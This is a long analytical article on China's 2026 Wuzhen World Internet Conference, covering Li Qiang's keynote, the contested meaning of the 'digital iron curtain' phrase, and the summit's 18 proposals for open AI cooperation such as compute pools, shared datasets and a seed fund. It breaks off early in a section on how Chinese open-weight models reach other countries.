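# China's call for open AI cooperation at the 2026 Wuzhen Summit

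## The Wuzhen Summit and the terms used there

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that China would innovate openly, share knowledge with other countries and oppose a "digital iron curtain". Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026) reported his remarks the same day. At the conference's main forum, the organizers issued the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence, a set of 18 proposals.

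The Wuzhen Summit is an annual meeting in Wuzhen, an old canal town in Zhejiang province near Shanghai. Government officials, technology executives and researchers have met there every year since 2014 to discuss how the internet should develop and who should govern it. Chinese state media, especially the news agency Xinhua, produced most of the coverage of the 2026 summit, and their figures for guests, exhibitors and deals come from the organizers.

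### Who runs the summit

The summit began as a government event. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Zhejiang provincial government co-hosted it, according to *World Internet Conference and China’s Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* (Yang, 2024), a study of the conference's first decade. The Cyberspace Administration regulates and censors the Chinese internet and sits directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee.

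On 12 July 2022 the conference also became an organization, with headquarters in Beijing. Since then "World Internet Conference", or WIC, has been the name of a body as well as of an event. The World Internet Conference (2024) names six founding members:

- GSMA, the worldwide trade association of mobile network operators
- CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, which belongs to the Cyberspace Administration
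- the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's .cn domain names
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that also develops the Qwen AI models
- Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat
- Zhijiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou that usually appears in English as Zhejiang Lab

Only GSMA comes from outside China.

Chinese officials and media call the WIC an "international organization", but unlike UN agencies, it does not rest on a treaty between states. Its members are companies, industry associations, research institutes, international organizations and individuals, about 190 from some 40 countries by its 2024 count. The members hold a General Assembly every five years, a Council acts for them in between, and a Secretariat does the daily work. A body with this membership cannot make rules for governments, so its declarations, reports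 and initiatives have no legal force.

The WIC still has close ties to the Chinese state. When it was founded, Jiaxing Li reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'* that Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the Cyberspace Administration, would head it. A year later, China Daily (2023) listed Zhuang as chair and Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency, as vice-chair. David Bandurski, the director of a research group that follows Chinese media, was more critical in China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022). He expected the Cyberspace Administration to run the WIC's secretariat from its own offices, which would make the WIC "a limb of the Party's formal external propaganda apparatus". He wrote this in the week of the founding, basing his forecast on the Party's usual practice, and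 he had no evidence yet of how the secretariat worked. Zhuang's two posts are documented, however, and show that the regulator was involved in the organization from the start.

The WIC organized the 2026 summit and the Zhejiang government handled local arrangements, according to Xinhua's *China's World Internet Conference summit to focus on open-source AI* (2026).

### Cyber sovereignty and the "shared future"

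In its early years, the summit's main purpose was to win acceptance for cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses, including which sites people can open and what companies must do with their data. A white paper presented at the 2019 summit, which Yang quotes, defined it as "the extension of national sovereignty to cyberspace". The United States and most Western governments have favored the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civic groups take part in decisions alongside governments. Cyber sovereignty can involve blocking foreign services, as China does with Google, Facebook and many others through its system of filters, the Great Firewall.

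The first attempt to get the principle into a joint document came at the 2014 summit, when someone slid a draft declaration under the doors of guests' hotel rooms shortly before midnight. It called for "respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations", the China Media Project recounts. Few guests signed it, according to *Protecting the open internet from China’s latest governance body*, a Brookings commentary by the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis.

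In 2015 Xi Jinping attended in person and spoke of building a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". His speech went out on YouTube, which China blocks, and the organizers gave guests special passes to get around the Great Firewall. The "shared future" phrase has been the summit's slogan for most of the years since. It is hard to tell from the words alone what it commits anyone to. Yang makes the same complaint and adds that Chinese foreign policy slogans often start out vague and acquire their content later. Xi gave the phrase some content in the speech by setting out four principles: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He also made five proposals, on network infrastructure, cultural exchange, the digital economy, security, and a fairer system of governance.

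The slogan has included openness since 2015, always alongside sovereignty. In official doctrine the two are compatible, though foreign listeners may hear a tension between them. A Chinese official who uses the slogan to call for open cooperation therefore still maintains the state's claim to control its own network.

It is hard to say how many governments the conference has persuaded. Yang used incomplete public records to list the governments that attend regularly, and found that most were from developing countries. She also found that 52 of the 119 states that voted in 2018 for a new UN working group on cybersecurity were frequent guests at Wuzhen. That overlap is consistent with the summit helping China build alliances, but governments that already distrusted the Western model had their own reasons to attend and to vote that way. Yang did not set out to measure the conference's effect.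 In 2022, Komaitis thought the WIC was unlikely to displace the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on the same questions. The forum is open to interested parties worldwide, while Wuzhen is by invitation.

Major Western governments kept their distance during the summit's first decade, in what Yang calls a de facto boycott. Western business leaders still attended, including Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai while they were heading Apple and Google. At least one senior European politician took part in 2026. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reported that Spain's second deputy prime minister spoke at the opening.

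### Guests, exhibitors and deals

About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the 2026 summit, held from 2 to 5 November. The 2025 summit drew over 1,600 guests from more than 130 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit eyes open, inclusive digital future* (2025). *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* (2025), a notice from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives the same figures, but WIPO supported that summit and may have taken them from the organizers. The number of sub-forums, the smaller sessions on single topics, rose from 24 to 27, the most in any year.

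Much of the four-day event in Wuzhen is a trade fair, the Light of Internet Expo, which runs alongside the speeches. There, 671 companies from 54 countries and regions showed more than 1,000 products, according to *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In a mock pharmacy, a robot picked out medicines in different kinds of packaging, and at another stand robots sewed garments and attached the buttons, according to *世界互联网大会乌镇峰会凝聚全球数字治理共识* (新华社, 2026), a Chinese-language dispatch. Tencent gave the middle of its stand to a new open model, Hy4 preview.

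Companies and local governments also use the week to sign contracts. The organizers announced 116 digital-economy projects worth over 116.3 billion yuan (very roughly 17 billion US dollars), according to 陈 (2026) in *本届乌镇峰会提出18条倡议促开放发展 数字经济领域签约额超1163亿元*, an article on the provincial news site Zhejiang Online. The projects cover AI, robots, machine tools and what Chinese planners call the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. The total was 12 percent higher than in 2025, which puts the 2025 total at about 104 billion yuan.

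A total like this is a sum of signed intentions. 陈 does not name the parties or give a schedule, so one cannot tell how much of the money is new or when anyone will spend it. The host town's gains are easier to see. Its annual output rose from under 3 billion yuan before the first summit to 11.51 billion in 2025, though China's economy as a whole also grew a great deal over those years. Zhejiang has good commercial reasons to want the summit back every November, apart from any diplomatic benefit.

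### Open source as the theme of 2026

The theme of the 2026 summit was "Open Source and Openness, Joint Contribution and Shared Benefits", followed by the usual line about a shared future. "Open source" had never before been the core keyword of a summit theme, according to 经济参考报's *乌镇峰会话“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026), an article in a Chinese economic newspaper. The earlier themes support this. Those Yang lists for 2014 to 2023 refer to innovation, the digital economy, trust and "digital civilization". Openness appeared in the 2017, 2019 and 2025 themes as a general virtue of international relations, but in 2026 the organizers attached it to a particular way of releasing technology.

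They built much of the program around the choice. The main forum included an "AI Wuzhen Dialogue" for the first time, where developers of open models discussed why they release them and what risks follow. A new Open Source Ecosystem Experience Pavilion showed work by DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, along with Alibaba's Qwen and a science model from Zhejiang Lab. The summit also had its first Action Initiative and, on a smaller scale, its first contest for companies that consist of one person and a set of AI agents. 新华网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会热点聚焦* (2026) noted that members of the public could book visits for the first time. The main Chinese speaker was also more senior than in 2025, with the premier giving the keynote instead of the head of the Party's Publicity Department.

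The term "open source" comes from software and fits AI only loosely. Strictly, it describes programs whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. What an AI model can do depends less on its code than on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust as the model trains on large amounts of text and other data. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets other people download those numbers, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The developer may keep the training data and training code private, and many do.

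At Wuzhen, people usually used "open source" to mean open-weight models, though some meant more. Feng Wen, chief architect of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said in the dialogue that open source now goes beyond releasing weights, and that many teams also publish their evaluation methods, records of what went wrong and ideas for modifications (陈, 2026, *全球开源领军者的“中国之约” AI时代如何修炼“内功心法*, Zhejiang Online). Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, proposed norms that would treat models, code and data as separate layers, each with its own degree of openness, according to 崔 and 王 (2026), in *开源开放激发全球创新活力*, in the official Science and Technology Daily. Because a developer can open one layer and keep another closed, a buyer or regulator learns fairly little from the label "open source" until they know which parts the developer has released and on what license.

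Feng described countries and companies training an open model further on their own data until it specializes in their field. A hospital group, for instance, could download the weights and continue the training on its medical records inside its own data center, so that no record leaves the building. A doctor who opens a chatbot in a browser can type questions and read the answers, but the weights stay on the provider's computers, so the doctor cannot retrain the model or keep using an old version after the provider withdraws it. Some providers sell limited further training on their closed models, but the customer never holds the resulting weights.

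All of this takes compute, the chips and data-center capacity needed to train or run a model, which a free download does not supply. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen language-model project at Alibaba, said at the dialogue that many researchers have plenty of imagination but lack compute, as 崔 and 王 report. He suggested that developers release small and medium-sized models, which university groups can experiment with at fairly low cost. The largest open models need far more hardware than most such groups own.

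## What Li Qiang said and what "digital iron curtain" means

Li Qiang gave the keynote on the morning of 3 November. The only account published in the first few hours was a summary, or readout, which 新华网, Xinhua's Chinese website, posted just after one o'clock. The full Chinese text and an official English translation, *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang* (2026), were online by late afternoon. That night Xinhua's *Keynote speech by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at opening ceremony* (2026) added an English text as an attachment. The readout follows the outline of the speech closely, but in the passage on the "digital iron curtain" Xinhua cut a clause and changed the order, which alters what the phrase appears to be about.

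### The three observations

Li made three main points in his speech: the internet is changing fundamentally, its development should put people first, and countries should work together to build a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". He mentioned AI in all three, but treated it as a stage in the internet's development rather than a separate subject.

Li argued that the internet has grown from infrastructure into a way of life, and from a technical tool into a force that changes whole industries. Now that large models and AI agents run on it, he said, it produces information as well as carrying it. In the official translation, it is beginning to acquire capabilities for "self-learning, decision-making, execution and autonomous evolution". Li presented this as good news. In his next observation, he described a choice between technological supremacy and a people-centered approach,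 and raised four concerns.

Li began with the relationship between people and machines. Machines are taking over work that only humans could once do, and many people fear that machines will end up controlling them. Li said that human agency "must remain paramount" and that machines must stay trustworthy tools that help people get better jobs. He called keeping technology under human control an urgent challenge but proposed no method for doing it.

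Li gave more concrete examples when he discussed the ethics of algorithms and models, and several concern how companies behave. He said software that puts efficiency above everything can trap ordinary workers in its demands, and sellers can use what they know about their customers to charge some of them more for the same thing. He also said biased algorithms can deepen social divisions, and feeds that show people only what they already believe can harden their views. Li said new technologies should rest on "the common values of humanity", but he did not list those values.

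He then turned to security, saying that an attack on software that runs power grids, factories and homes can have physical effects. Li also mentioned data theft, deepfakes, disinformation, hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and data poisoning, in which someone plants bad data in the material a model learns from. He did not mention open-weight models here, although their developers were discussing the risks of releasing them at the same summit.

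His last concern was the digital divide. More than 2 billion people still have no internet access, he said, and countries differ widely in their large models, data, compute and networks. He expected AI to make this worse through the Matthew effect, in which those who already have much gain more. Without effective measures, the gap between rich and poor countries could become a lasting rift.

### The four pledges

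Li set out the policy in his third observation, under four aims. For each aim, he said what countries should do and then what China would do. The table summarizes both from the full Chinese text, a Xinhua dispatch that the military news site 中国军网 republished.

| Aim | What countries should do | What China will do |
|---|---|---|
| Development through technology | Invest in innovation, encourage open source and openness, work jointly on hard problems, support large-scale use of new products | Keep innovating with open doors, promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing, help build an open global system of digital innovation |
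| Digital security | Cooperate on security, prevent loss of control and misuse, oppose overstretching national security and building a "digital iron curtain" | Respect every country's reasonable cybersecurity concerns and face security challenges together |
| Shared benefits | Attend to the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South, and prevent new unfairness | Carry out the Global Development Initiative and support digital infrastructure, training and technical ability in the Global South |
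| Dialogue and multilateral governance | Cooperate despite differences, avoid stirring up friction, practice "true multilateralism" | Provide platforms for dialogue and consultation |

The Global South is the summit's name for developing countries. The Global Development Initiative is a development cooperation program that Xi Jinping announced in 2021. Li's wish for a more just and equitable order of internet governance, in the last row, also echoes the title of Xi's speech in Shanghai that July.

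None of the pledges comes with a sum of money, a deadline or a named project. "Technology transfer" could mean anything from a training course to the designs for a factory. Li did not say which technologies he meant or on what terms China would transfer them, so it would be hard to show that China had broken the promise.

Li mentioned open source, the theme of the whole summit, only once in his speech. It appears in the first row, among the things that countries in general should encourage. For China's own part, he used a plainer expression, 开门搞创新, roughly "innovating with the door open". Neither of Xinhua's two readouts mentions open source. I would not put much weight on this, since the summit's organizers had their own document on open AI to issue. Still, Li did not personally promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing their models.

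### Where the phrase stands

In the full text, the sentence about the iron curtain comes in the middle of the passage on security. Li first called for practical cooperation against the misuse of technology. "At the same time," he said, countries must oppose stretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全概念) and building a "digital iron curtain" (数字铁幕). He then promised that China would respect other countries' cybersecurity concerns.

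Xinhua's readout and its English version both put the promise of respect first and the iron curtain last, and both omit the clause on national security. Many English readers will have seen the phrase "digital iron curtain" in this form, because Tao and Yin opened their Global Times article with the English version.

The cut may simply be for length, because the readout condenses everything else too. Even so, in the speech Li asked all countries to oppose an iron curtain, while the readout presents this opposition as part of China's own position. The speech also indicates that he meant barriers that governments justify with excessive national security claims. Someone who read only the readout could take the phrase for a general plea for openness.

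In both versions, the phrase appears under the aim of security, while open innovation and knowledge sharing come under a different aim. Li therefore did not say that every barrier to technology is an iron curtain, or that a country that opposes iron curtains must share what it has. His position leaves room for governments to impose restrictions based on cybersecurity concerns that China respects.

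Li promised to respect concerns that are 合理, which usually means "reasonable" and which Xinhua translated as "legitimate". Either word implies that some concerns do not qualify, but neither the speech nor the readout contains a test for deciding which. Suppose a government bars its civil servants from using a Chinese chatbot because the provider stores conversations in China. Li's words would allow Beijing either to accept this as a reasonable precaution about official data or to call it an overstretched idea of security.

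A usable test would have to settle questions such as whether the government must show evidence of a risk, whether a narrower measure would have been enough, and whether the same rule applies to suppliers from every country. It would also apply to China, which restricts foreign online services partly on security grounds. Leaving the test out lets China judge each case as it comes. Other governments that invoke national security keep the same freedom, but the vagueness makes the promise of respect hard to rely on.

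### Mao Ning's answer the same day

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the speech's main points at her regular press conference that afternoon. A reporter had asked her to say more about the summit and give China's view of three risks of the AI era: the abuse of technology, the digital divide and 泛安全化 (treating too many things as security matters). Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published the full question without naming the reporter.

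The question included the idea that was missing from Xinhua's readout. The reporter may have listened to the speech or already known the term from earlier Chinese statements.

Mao answered largely in Li's words. She said that technology should extend people's abilities and should not make people subordinate to it, and that China would keep innovating openly and sharing knowledge. Yicai's short item ends there, but Tao and Yin also reported her remarks on security. She said that China would respect the legitimate concerns of all countries and oppose erecting "digital iron curtains". The plural is a translator's choice, since Chinese nouns do not mark number.

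In these reports, Mao did not name a country or a measure, or explain what counts as overstretching security, although the reporter had raised it. Her answer confirms that the phrase was an official line rather than the premier's own embellishment, but it does not clarify what the phrase means.

### From Churchill's curtain to Li's

The image comes from the Cold War. Winston Churchill made it famous on 5 March 1946 in Fulton, Missouri, when he said that "an iron curtain has descended across the Continent" of Europe. Others had used the expression before him, but his speech fixed its meaning. It referred to a barrier put up by the Soviet side, and people who used it were accusing a communist government of shutting its own population off from the rest of the world.

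Western politicians and writers applied the accusation to the internet. In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, warned in a speech on internet freedom that "a new information curtain is descending across much of the world". She meant governments that block websites and punish people for what they write online, and China was one of her examples. After Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter in March 2022, Western commentators spoke of a digital iron curtain there too, by which they still meant a barrier built by the state that censors.

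A different usage grew out of the trade and technology disputes between the United States and China. In November 2018, Henry Paulson, a former US treasury secretary, warned of an "Economic Iron Curtain" that both countries could help create. In May 2019, when Google cut off the Chinese phone maker Huawei after a US order, the New York Times ran a column by Li Yuan under a headline about the technology cold war getting its iron curtain. She described a wall that China had spent years building and that Washington was now sealing from the other side.

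Chinese officials were making a related argument by 2020, when the US State Department was promoting the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of other countries' telecom networks, app stores and cloud services. That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi responded by accusing "a certain country" of using security as a pretext to go after successful foreign firms. Li's sentence at Wuzhen likewise leaves the builder unnamed and describes a claim of security as excessive, but it adds Churchill's image of an iron curtain. Li's wording fits a state that shuts others out, whereas Churchill blamed a state for closing itself off.

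### Three readings of the phrase

Many listeners probably heard a complaint about the United States, and the full text supports that reading. Washington cites national security to justify limiting sales of advanced chips to China, and Li mentioned the overstretching of national security right next to the iron curtain. Mao was more direct weeks later, on 12 November, when the BBC asked her about an espionage case involving the chip company Nvidia and possible further limits on technology exports. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026), she replied that the United States should stop inventing spy stories "as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions".

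Four days later, a reporter asked her about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported that she called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed and exclusive circles.

Both answers resemble Li's sentence in substance, but Mao did not use the words "digital iron curtain" in either report, and she was responding to questions about particular events. Her answers show what Chinese officials were complaining about that month, but they cannot prove what Li meant on 3 November. Li may have avoided naming the United States for diplomatic reasons, since reporters were already expecting the two presidents to meet later in November and Mao herself spoke of building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Because he named no country, the phrase can also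 cover other governments that have restricted Chinese technology, including those that have acted against DeepSeek.

One can also read the phrase as an appeal to developing countries. Yang found that their governments have long made up most of the regular official guests at Wuzhen, and Li devoted one of his four concerns and one of his four pledges to the divide between rich and poor countries. An iron curtain might force a government that wants cheap networks and models to choose between Chinese and American suppliers, or cut it off from one of them. Li's offer of infrastructure and training is more attractive if the alternative is a divided market.

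The speech supports this reading less directly. The phrase "digital iron curtain" does not appear in the passage on the Global South, and Li never said that developing countries would suffer most from one. The Chinese embassy in Sierra Leone posted the official English translation on the day of the speech, which fits an effort to reach African readers, but embassies routinely post their leaders' speeches.

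The remaining possibility is that Li was defending cyber sovereignty. He said that countries have different ideas about governing cyberspace, that some disagreement is normal and that nobody should artificially worsen the friction. Together with the promise to respect each country's security concerns, this comes close to saying that every state may run its own network as it likes. He also spoke of multilateral governance, which in Chinese usage puts governments in charge. And he repeated the "shared future" slogan, which Xi linked to respect for cyber sovereignty in 2015.

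Yet the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the speech. China had not dropped the principle. In July 2026 it submitted a position paper on cyber governance to a new permanent UN forum on the security of information technology, and Fudan University's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) described the country's stance as advocacy for "digital sovereignty and inclusive development". Li may have left the word out because it fits poorly with a summit about openness, or because he expected his audience to infer it.

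Of the three readings, the complaint about US restrictions has the strongest support, because only it explains why Li mentioned national security in the same sentence. The other two could also be correct. A protest against American controls can also appeal to governments that dislike having to choose sides, without conceding anything about China's own filters. Li did not mention those filters. They would be the most obvious example of a digital iron curtain in Churchill's sense, but Li's wording lets China count them among the reasonable security measures that other countries ought to respect.

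## The summit's 18 proposals for open AI

On 4 November, the day after Li's speech, the World Internet Conference issued the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence (携手构建全球开放人工智能行动倡议). Li had only urged countries in general to encourage open source, while the Initiative names things they could create together, such as shared pools of compute and a fund for open-source projects.

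The press reported little of what the 18 proposals contain. The state broadcaster CCTV summarized them in three sentences, which a Chinese financial site republished the same evening as *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议* (金融界, 2026). Other reports give only the number of proposals and the headings. On 9 November Shanghai's internet regulator published an infographic on all 18, *一图读懂｜全球AI如何“开源开放”？* (网信上海, 2026). The news reports confirm only four specific measures, all in CCTV's summary. The document may contain details that the summary omits, so the gaps described below are gaps in the reporting and not necessarily in the document.

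### The four headings

The proposals come under four headings, which 科技日报's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) gives in English: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. These headings match the four aims of Li's speech almost one for one, with the last two in reverse order. The drafters may have worked from the same outline as his speechwriters, though Chinese documents on AI governance often use similar headings.

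CCTV did not say which measure belongs under which heading. The compute pools, the datasets and the seed fund fit best under openness and development, and support for the Global South fits best under mutual benefit and inclusiveness. On that reading, two headings have no reported measures.

The best available hint about the proposals on security and trustworthiness is a speech that Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab gave at the main forum on 3 November. A year earlier, Wang was chief chair of the WIC's committee on AI, according to China Daily (2025). 崔 and 王 reported that he called for shared computing resources, high-quality datasets and public benchmarks, which anticipated two of the four measures that CCTV listed the next day. He also proposed that countries set up a joint system for responding to safety risks and harmful content. Zeng Yi, a chair of the same committee in 2026, wanted the countries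 that lead in AI to go first and to warn one another about risks. The Initiative's security proposals may well resemble these ideas, but neither man was presenting the document.

Less information is available about the proposals on dialogue and governance. In *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚 and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Science and Technology Daily, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, described a division of labor. Bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, would write technical standards, and Wuzhen would continue to bring different groups together and build agreement. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the union's study group on security, hoped that Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards, because AI systems from different makers cannot work together without them.

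### The argument for pooling

CCTV's summary also gives the reasoning behind the Initiative. Compute, data and talent matter more and more in AI, but a few countries and companies hold most of them, so only a minority can develop and apply foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. This may create a new digital divide, so the Initiative calls on countries to build up these resources together and share them.

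The first step is hard to dispute for model development. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which most countries do not have. Applying a model takes far less hardware, and a university or a ministry can adapt a medium-sized open one. A country that cannot train its own foundation model may therefore still use AI widely, but outsiders would decide how well the model handles its languages and, if it relies on an online service, what the service costs and whether it continues.

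Pooling also works differently for each of the three resources. A developer who publishes a dataset still has it, and any number of people can copy it. Sharing compute means giving up capacity or buying more, because a chip running one group's experiment cannot run another's at the same time. Talent is harder still to share, because skilled people can move or teach, but nobody can copy them. None of the four reported measures deals with talent directly. The closest thing at the summit was a training course for people from developing countries, which 陈 listed separately from the Initiative without saying how many places it has.

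Several speakers defended openness for a different reason, arguing that it makes technology advance faster. In a roundup of the summit's results, 陈 quoted an unnamed Cyberspace Administration official as saying that AI is a vast, fast-moving field that draws on many disciplines, so progress depends on countries sharing technical resources. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said his company publishes its work so that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, arrives sooner. He thought this was better than using technical barriers to hold a short lead.

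Faster progress may not narrow the divide. If a lab publishes a better way to train models, anyone can read about it, but the organizations with the most chips can do the most with it. A method that cuts the cost of running a model would help poorer users more. Wang argued in his speech that the leading models' abilities are converging, so cost and the spread of applications are becoming the new dividing lines. If he is right, a pool of compute would do more good by running existing models cheaply for many people than by helping a few more countries train their own.

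Nobody at the summit seems to have quantified the economic benefit of open-source AI. Xinhua wrote that open-source AI has a measurable economic impact, but its article gives no measurement. The article cites the view of Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, that open-source AI could narrow the income gap between rich and poor economies.

### Shared pools of compute

A compute pool connects data centers so that people elsewhere can use their chips. A researcher sends in a job, software runs it wherever there is free capacity, and the results come back over the network. The chips stay in the host country and remain subject to its laws.

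According to CCTV, the Initiative calls on "all countries" (各国) to build such pools together and share them. This wording suggests that governments would contribute, but it doesn't specify how much each would pay or whether companies would pay too. The summary doesn't name an operator or give a rule for deciding who gets time on the chips.

The European Union had to settle these questions for its own supercomputers. The EU and participating states share the costs through a joint body called EuroHPC. A computing center in the host country runs each machine, and researchers apply for time. Half the capacity of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to EuroHPC, and the countries that helped pay for the machine divide the other half in proportion to their contributions.

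That last rule is fair to contributors, but it would defeat the purpose of the Wuzhen proposal, since the poorest countries would contribute least and so receive least. A pool meant to close a digital divide needs donors willing to take out less than they put in. China would be the obvious donor, although US export controls limit the advanced chips it can buy. None of the reports from the summit mentions an offer of capacity from China or anyone else.

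### Shared high-quality datasets

Most of the cost of a dataset comes from collecting the material, removing errors and duplicates, and labeling it, which often requires people who know the subject. Copying the finished dataset costs little. John Hoffman, the chairman of GSMA Ltd., told the main forum that phone companies already use advanced models for many tasks, but that the models still do not understand network data and technical standards well enough. He asked the telecommunications industry to build open models together and to share benchmark datasets, which are sets of test problems for comparing models.

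Developers want as much good training data as possible, but if test answers get into it, a model can score well by memorizing them. Whoever runs a shared collection of training and test data therefore has to keep some test questions private, even in an open project.

Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech that Mozilla began in 2017, is one way to organize such work. Volunteers read sentences aloud in their own languages, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, covers the running costs and has released the recordings with almost no restrictions on use. This works because the volunteers agree to donate their recordings. Medical records, news archives and factory data have owners or subjects who may object to sharing them, and many countries restrict sending such data abroad.

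CCTV again names only "all countries" as the builders and sharers of the datasets. It does not say who would hold the data, what license would apply, or who would judge whether the quality is high. The license would matter most to users, because a start-up could not build a product on a dataset that only universities may use.

### A seed fund for open source

Open-source projects often struggle to raise money because people can use the results without paying. A fund can cover some of the work that users don't pay for. Germany has done this with public money since 2022 through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays developers to maintain open-source software that many other programs rely on.

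The Initiative proposes a "seed fund" (种子基金). Seed money is usually a small early payment to start a project, so upkeep would need another source of money. CCTV's summary calls on countries to set up the fund but does not give its size, contributors, manager or method of choosing projects. The choice of projects matters because a grant to a university group in Senegal or Laos might pay for work that would not otherwise happen, while a grant to an established Chinese lab would speed up work that already has rich backers.

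The value of the business projects that companies and local governments signed during the summit does not indicate the fund's size. The projects came out of a separate conference on the digital economy, and 陈 does not connect any of that money with the Initiative.

### Local development in the Global South

Under the fourth measure, countries would support local development in the Global South on an "open base" (开放底座). Here the term most likely means an existing open-weight model that developers would train further for a local language or problem.

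Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen team said at the forum that the leading developers cannot properly cover every small language and specialized industry. Open models let outsiders adapt the technology for the users those companies do not reach, he said, and outsiders might do this better than the company that made the model.

This is the only one of the four measures whose beneficiaries CCTV's summary names. It is also the easiest to start, because the models are already available and no new institution is needed. Xinhua reported from the summit that a former Google scientist in Uganda has already used Qwen to build a farming adviser in local languages. The Initiative could add support, but the verb 支持 ("support") can mean anything from free computing time to a statement of approval.

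The measure could also benefit Chinese companies commercially. CCTV did not name the open base, and a developer could choose a model from any country, but Chinese companies publish many of the strongest candidates. A developer who adapts a free Chinese model may later rent computing capacity from the company that made it. This potential income makes the company's support more likely to last than charity alone would, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer its own model as the base.

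### Issuer, signatures and follow-up

Most of the reported measures call on countries to act, but the WIC issued the Initiative in its own name and cannot commit governments to building or paying for anything. China's ministries can make such commitments for China. In July, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation that also covers data and computing power, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

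科技日报 lists the Initiative among the summit's "outcome documents" and mentions no signatories. It reports that ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met at Wuzhen and exchanged views on AI cooperation, but does not say that they endorsed the proposals. The WIC published the Initiative in its own name, so it did not have to seek endorsements. At the first summit, in 2014, the organizers asked guests to agree to a draft declaration, but after objections the summit closed without adopting it.

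None of the news reports mentions a budget, a deadline or a way to check progress. The compute proposal could be made checkable by, for example, setting a number of chip-hours to be provided to users in low-income countries by the end of 2027 and naming the body that would publish the count. At the opening ceremony, Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, asked for openness to move from principle into practice and "tangible results". He was not commenting on the Initiative, which came out the next day, but his request is a reasonable standard for judging it.

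The follow-up in the days after 4 November consisted of publicity. The organizers presented the document again at their closing press conference on 5 November, 陈 included it in the roundup on 6 November, and Shanghai's regulator posted its infographic three days later. Neither of 陈's articles announces a first donor, a host for the compute or a manager for the fund.

### Whether its "openness" is wider than open source

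In the report on the closing press conference, 陈 wrote that the Initiative goes beyond open source in the narrow technical sense and treats openness as public infrastructure for the world's AI development and the starting point for governing it. The same sentence appears in 陈's roundup the next day, which suggests it came from the organizers. In the roundup, open source in AI mainly means publishing a model's code and weights.

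The Initiative covers more than a software license does. A license doesn't provide computers to run the software, training data or grants. Someone who has a large model's weights but no chips can do little with them, so the organizers have good reason to address more than the model itself.

The reported proposals are much looser, though, about what a developer has to do to count as open. A program's license shows whether it meets the strict definition of open source. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the US nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, extended it to AI, requiring the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data. CCTV's summary includes no such minimum. Wang's proposal for separate degrees of openness for models, code and data would be looser still, since he wanted the norms to respect each country's circumstances.

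Like public infrastructure, a compute pool needs electricity, repairs and staff every day, and its host can shut out a user or switch it off. Such resources widen the Initiative's openness, but they are easier to withdraw than a model, which its developer cannot take back once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance center at Alibaba's research institute, made a similar claim for the company. He told Gong and colleagues that Alibaba opens up its whole set of AI technologies, not only model weights, so that developers around the world can get ways to deploy models and 高性价比 ("good value for money") computing power. The Chinese term implies a price. A developer can keep a free model for good but has the computing power only while paying for it, so if both count as openness, an ordinary sale of cloud services does too.

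## How open Chinese models reach other countries

When Alibaba or DeepSeek releases an open-weight model, it usually uploads the files to Hugging Face, a website run by a US company where anyone can download AI models and datasets. A developer in Nairobi or a cloud company in Seattle can download the same files without signing a contract and run them without the Chinese company's help. Chinese labs had been releasing models this way for years before the Action Initiative, so there are already results to examine for this part of the Wuzhen program.

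### From the lab to the user

The lab pays for the most expensive step, which is training the model. It trains a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), then trains it further to follow instructions. This takes chips, a large staff and a collection of data that the lab rarely publishes.

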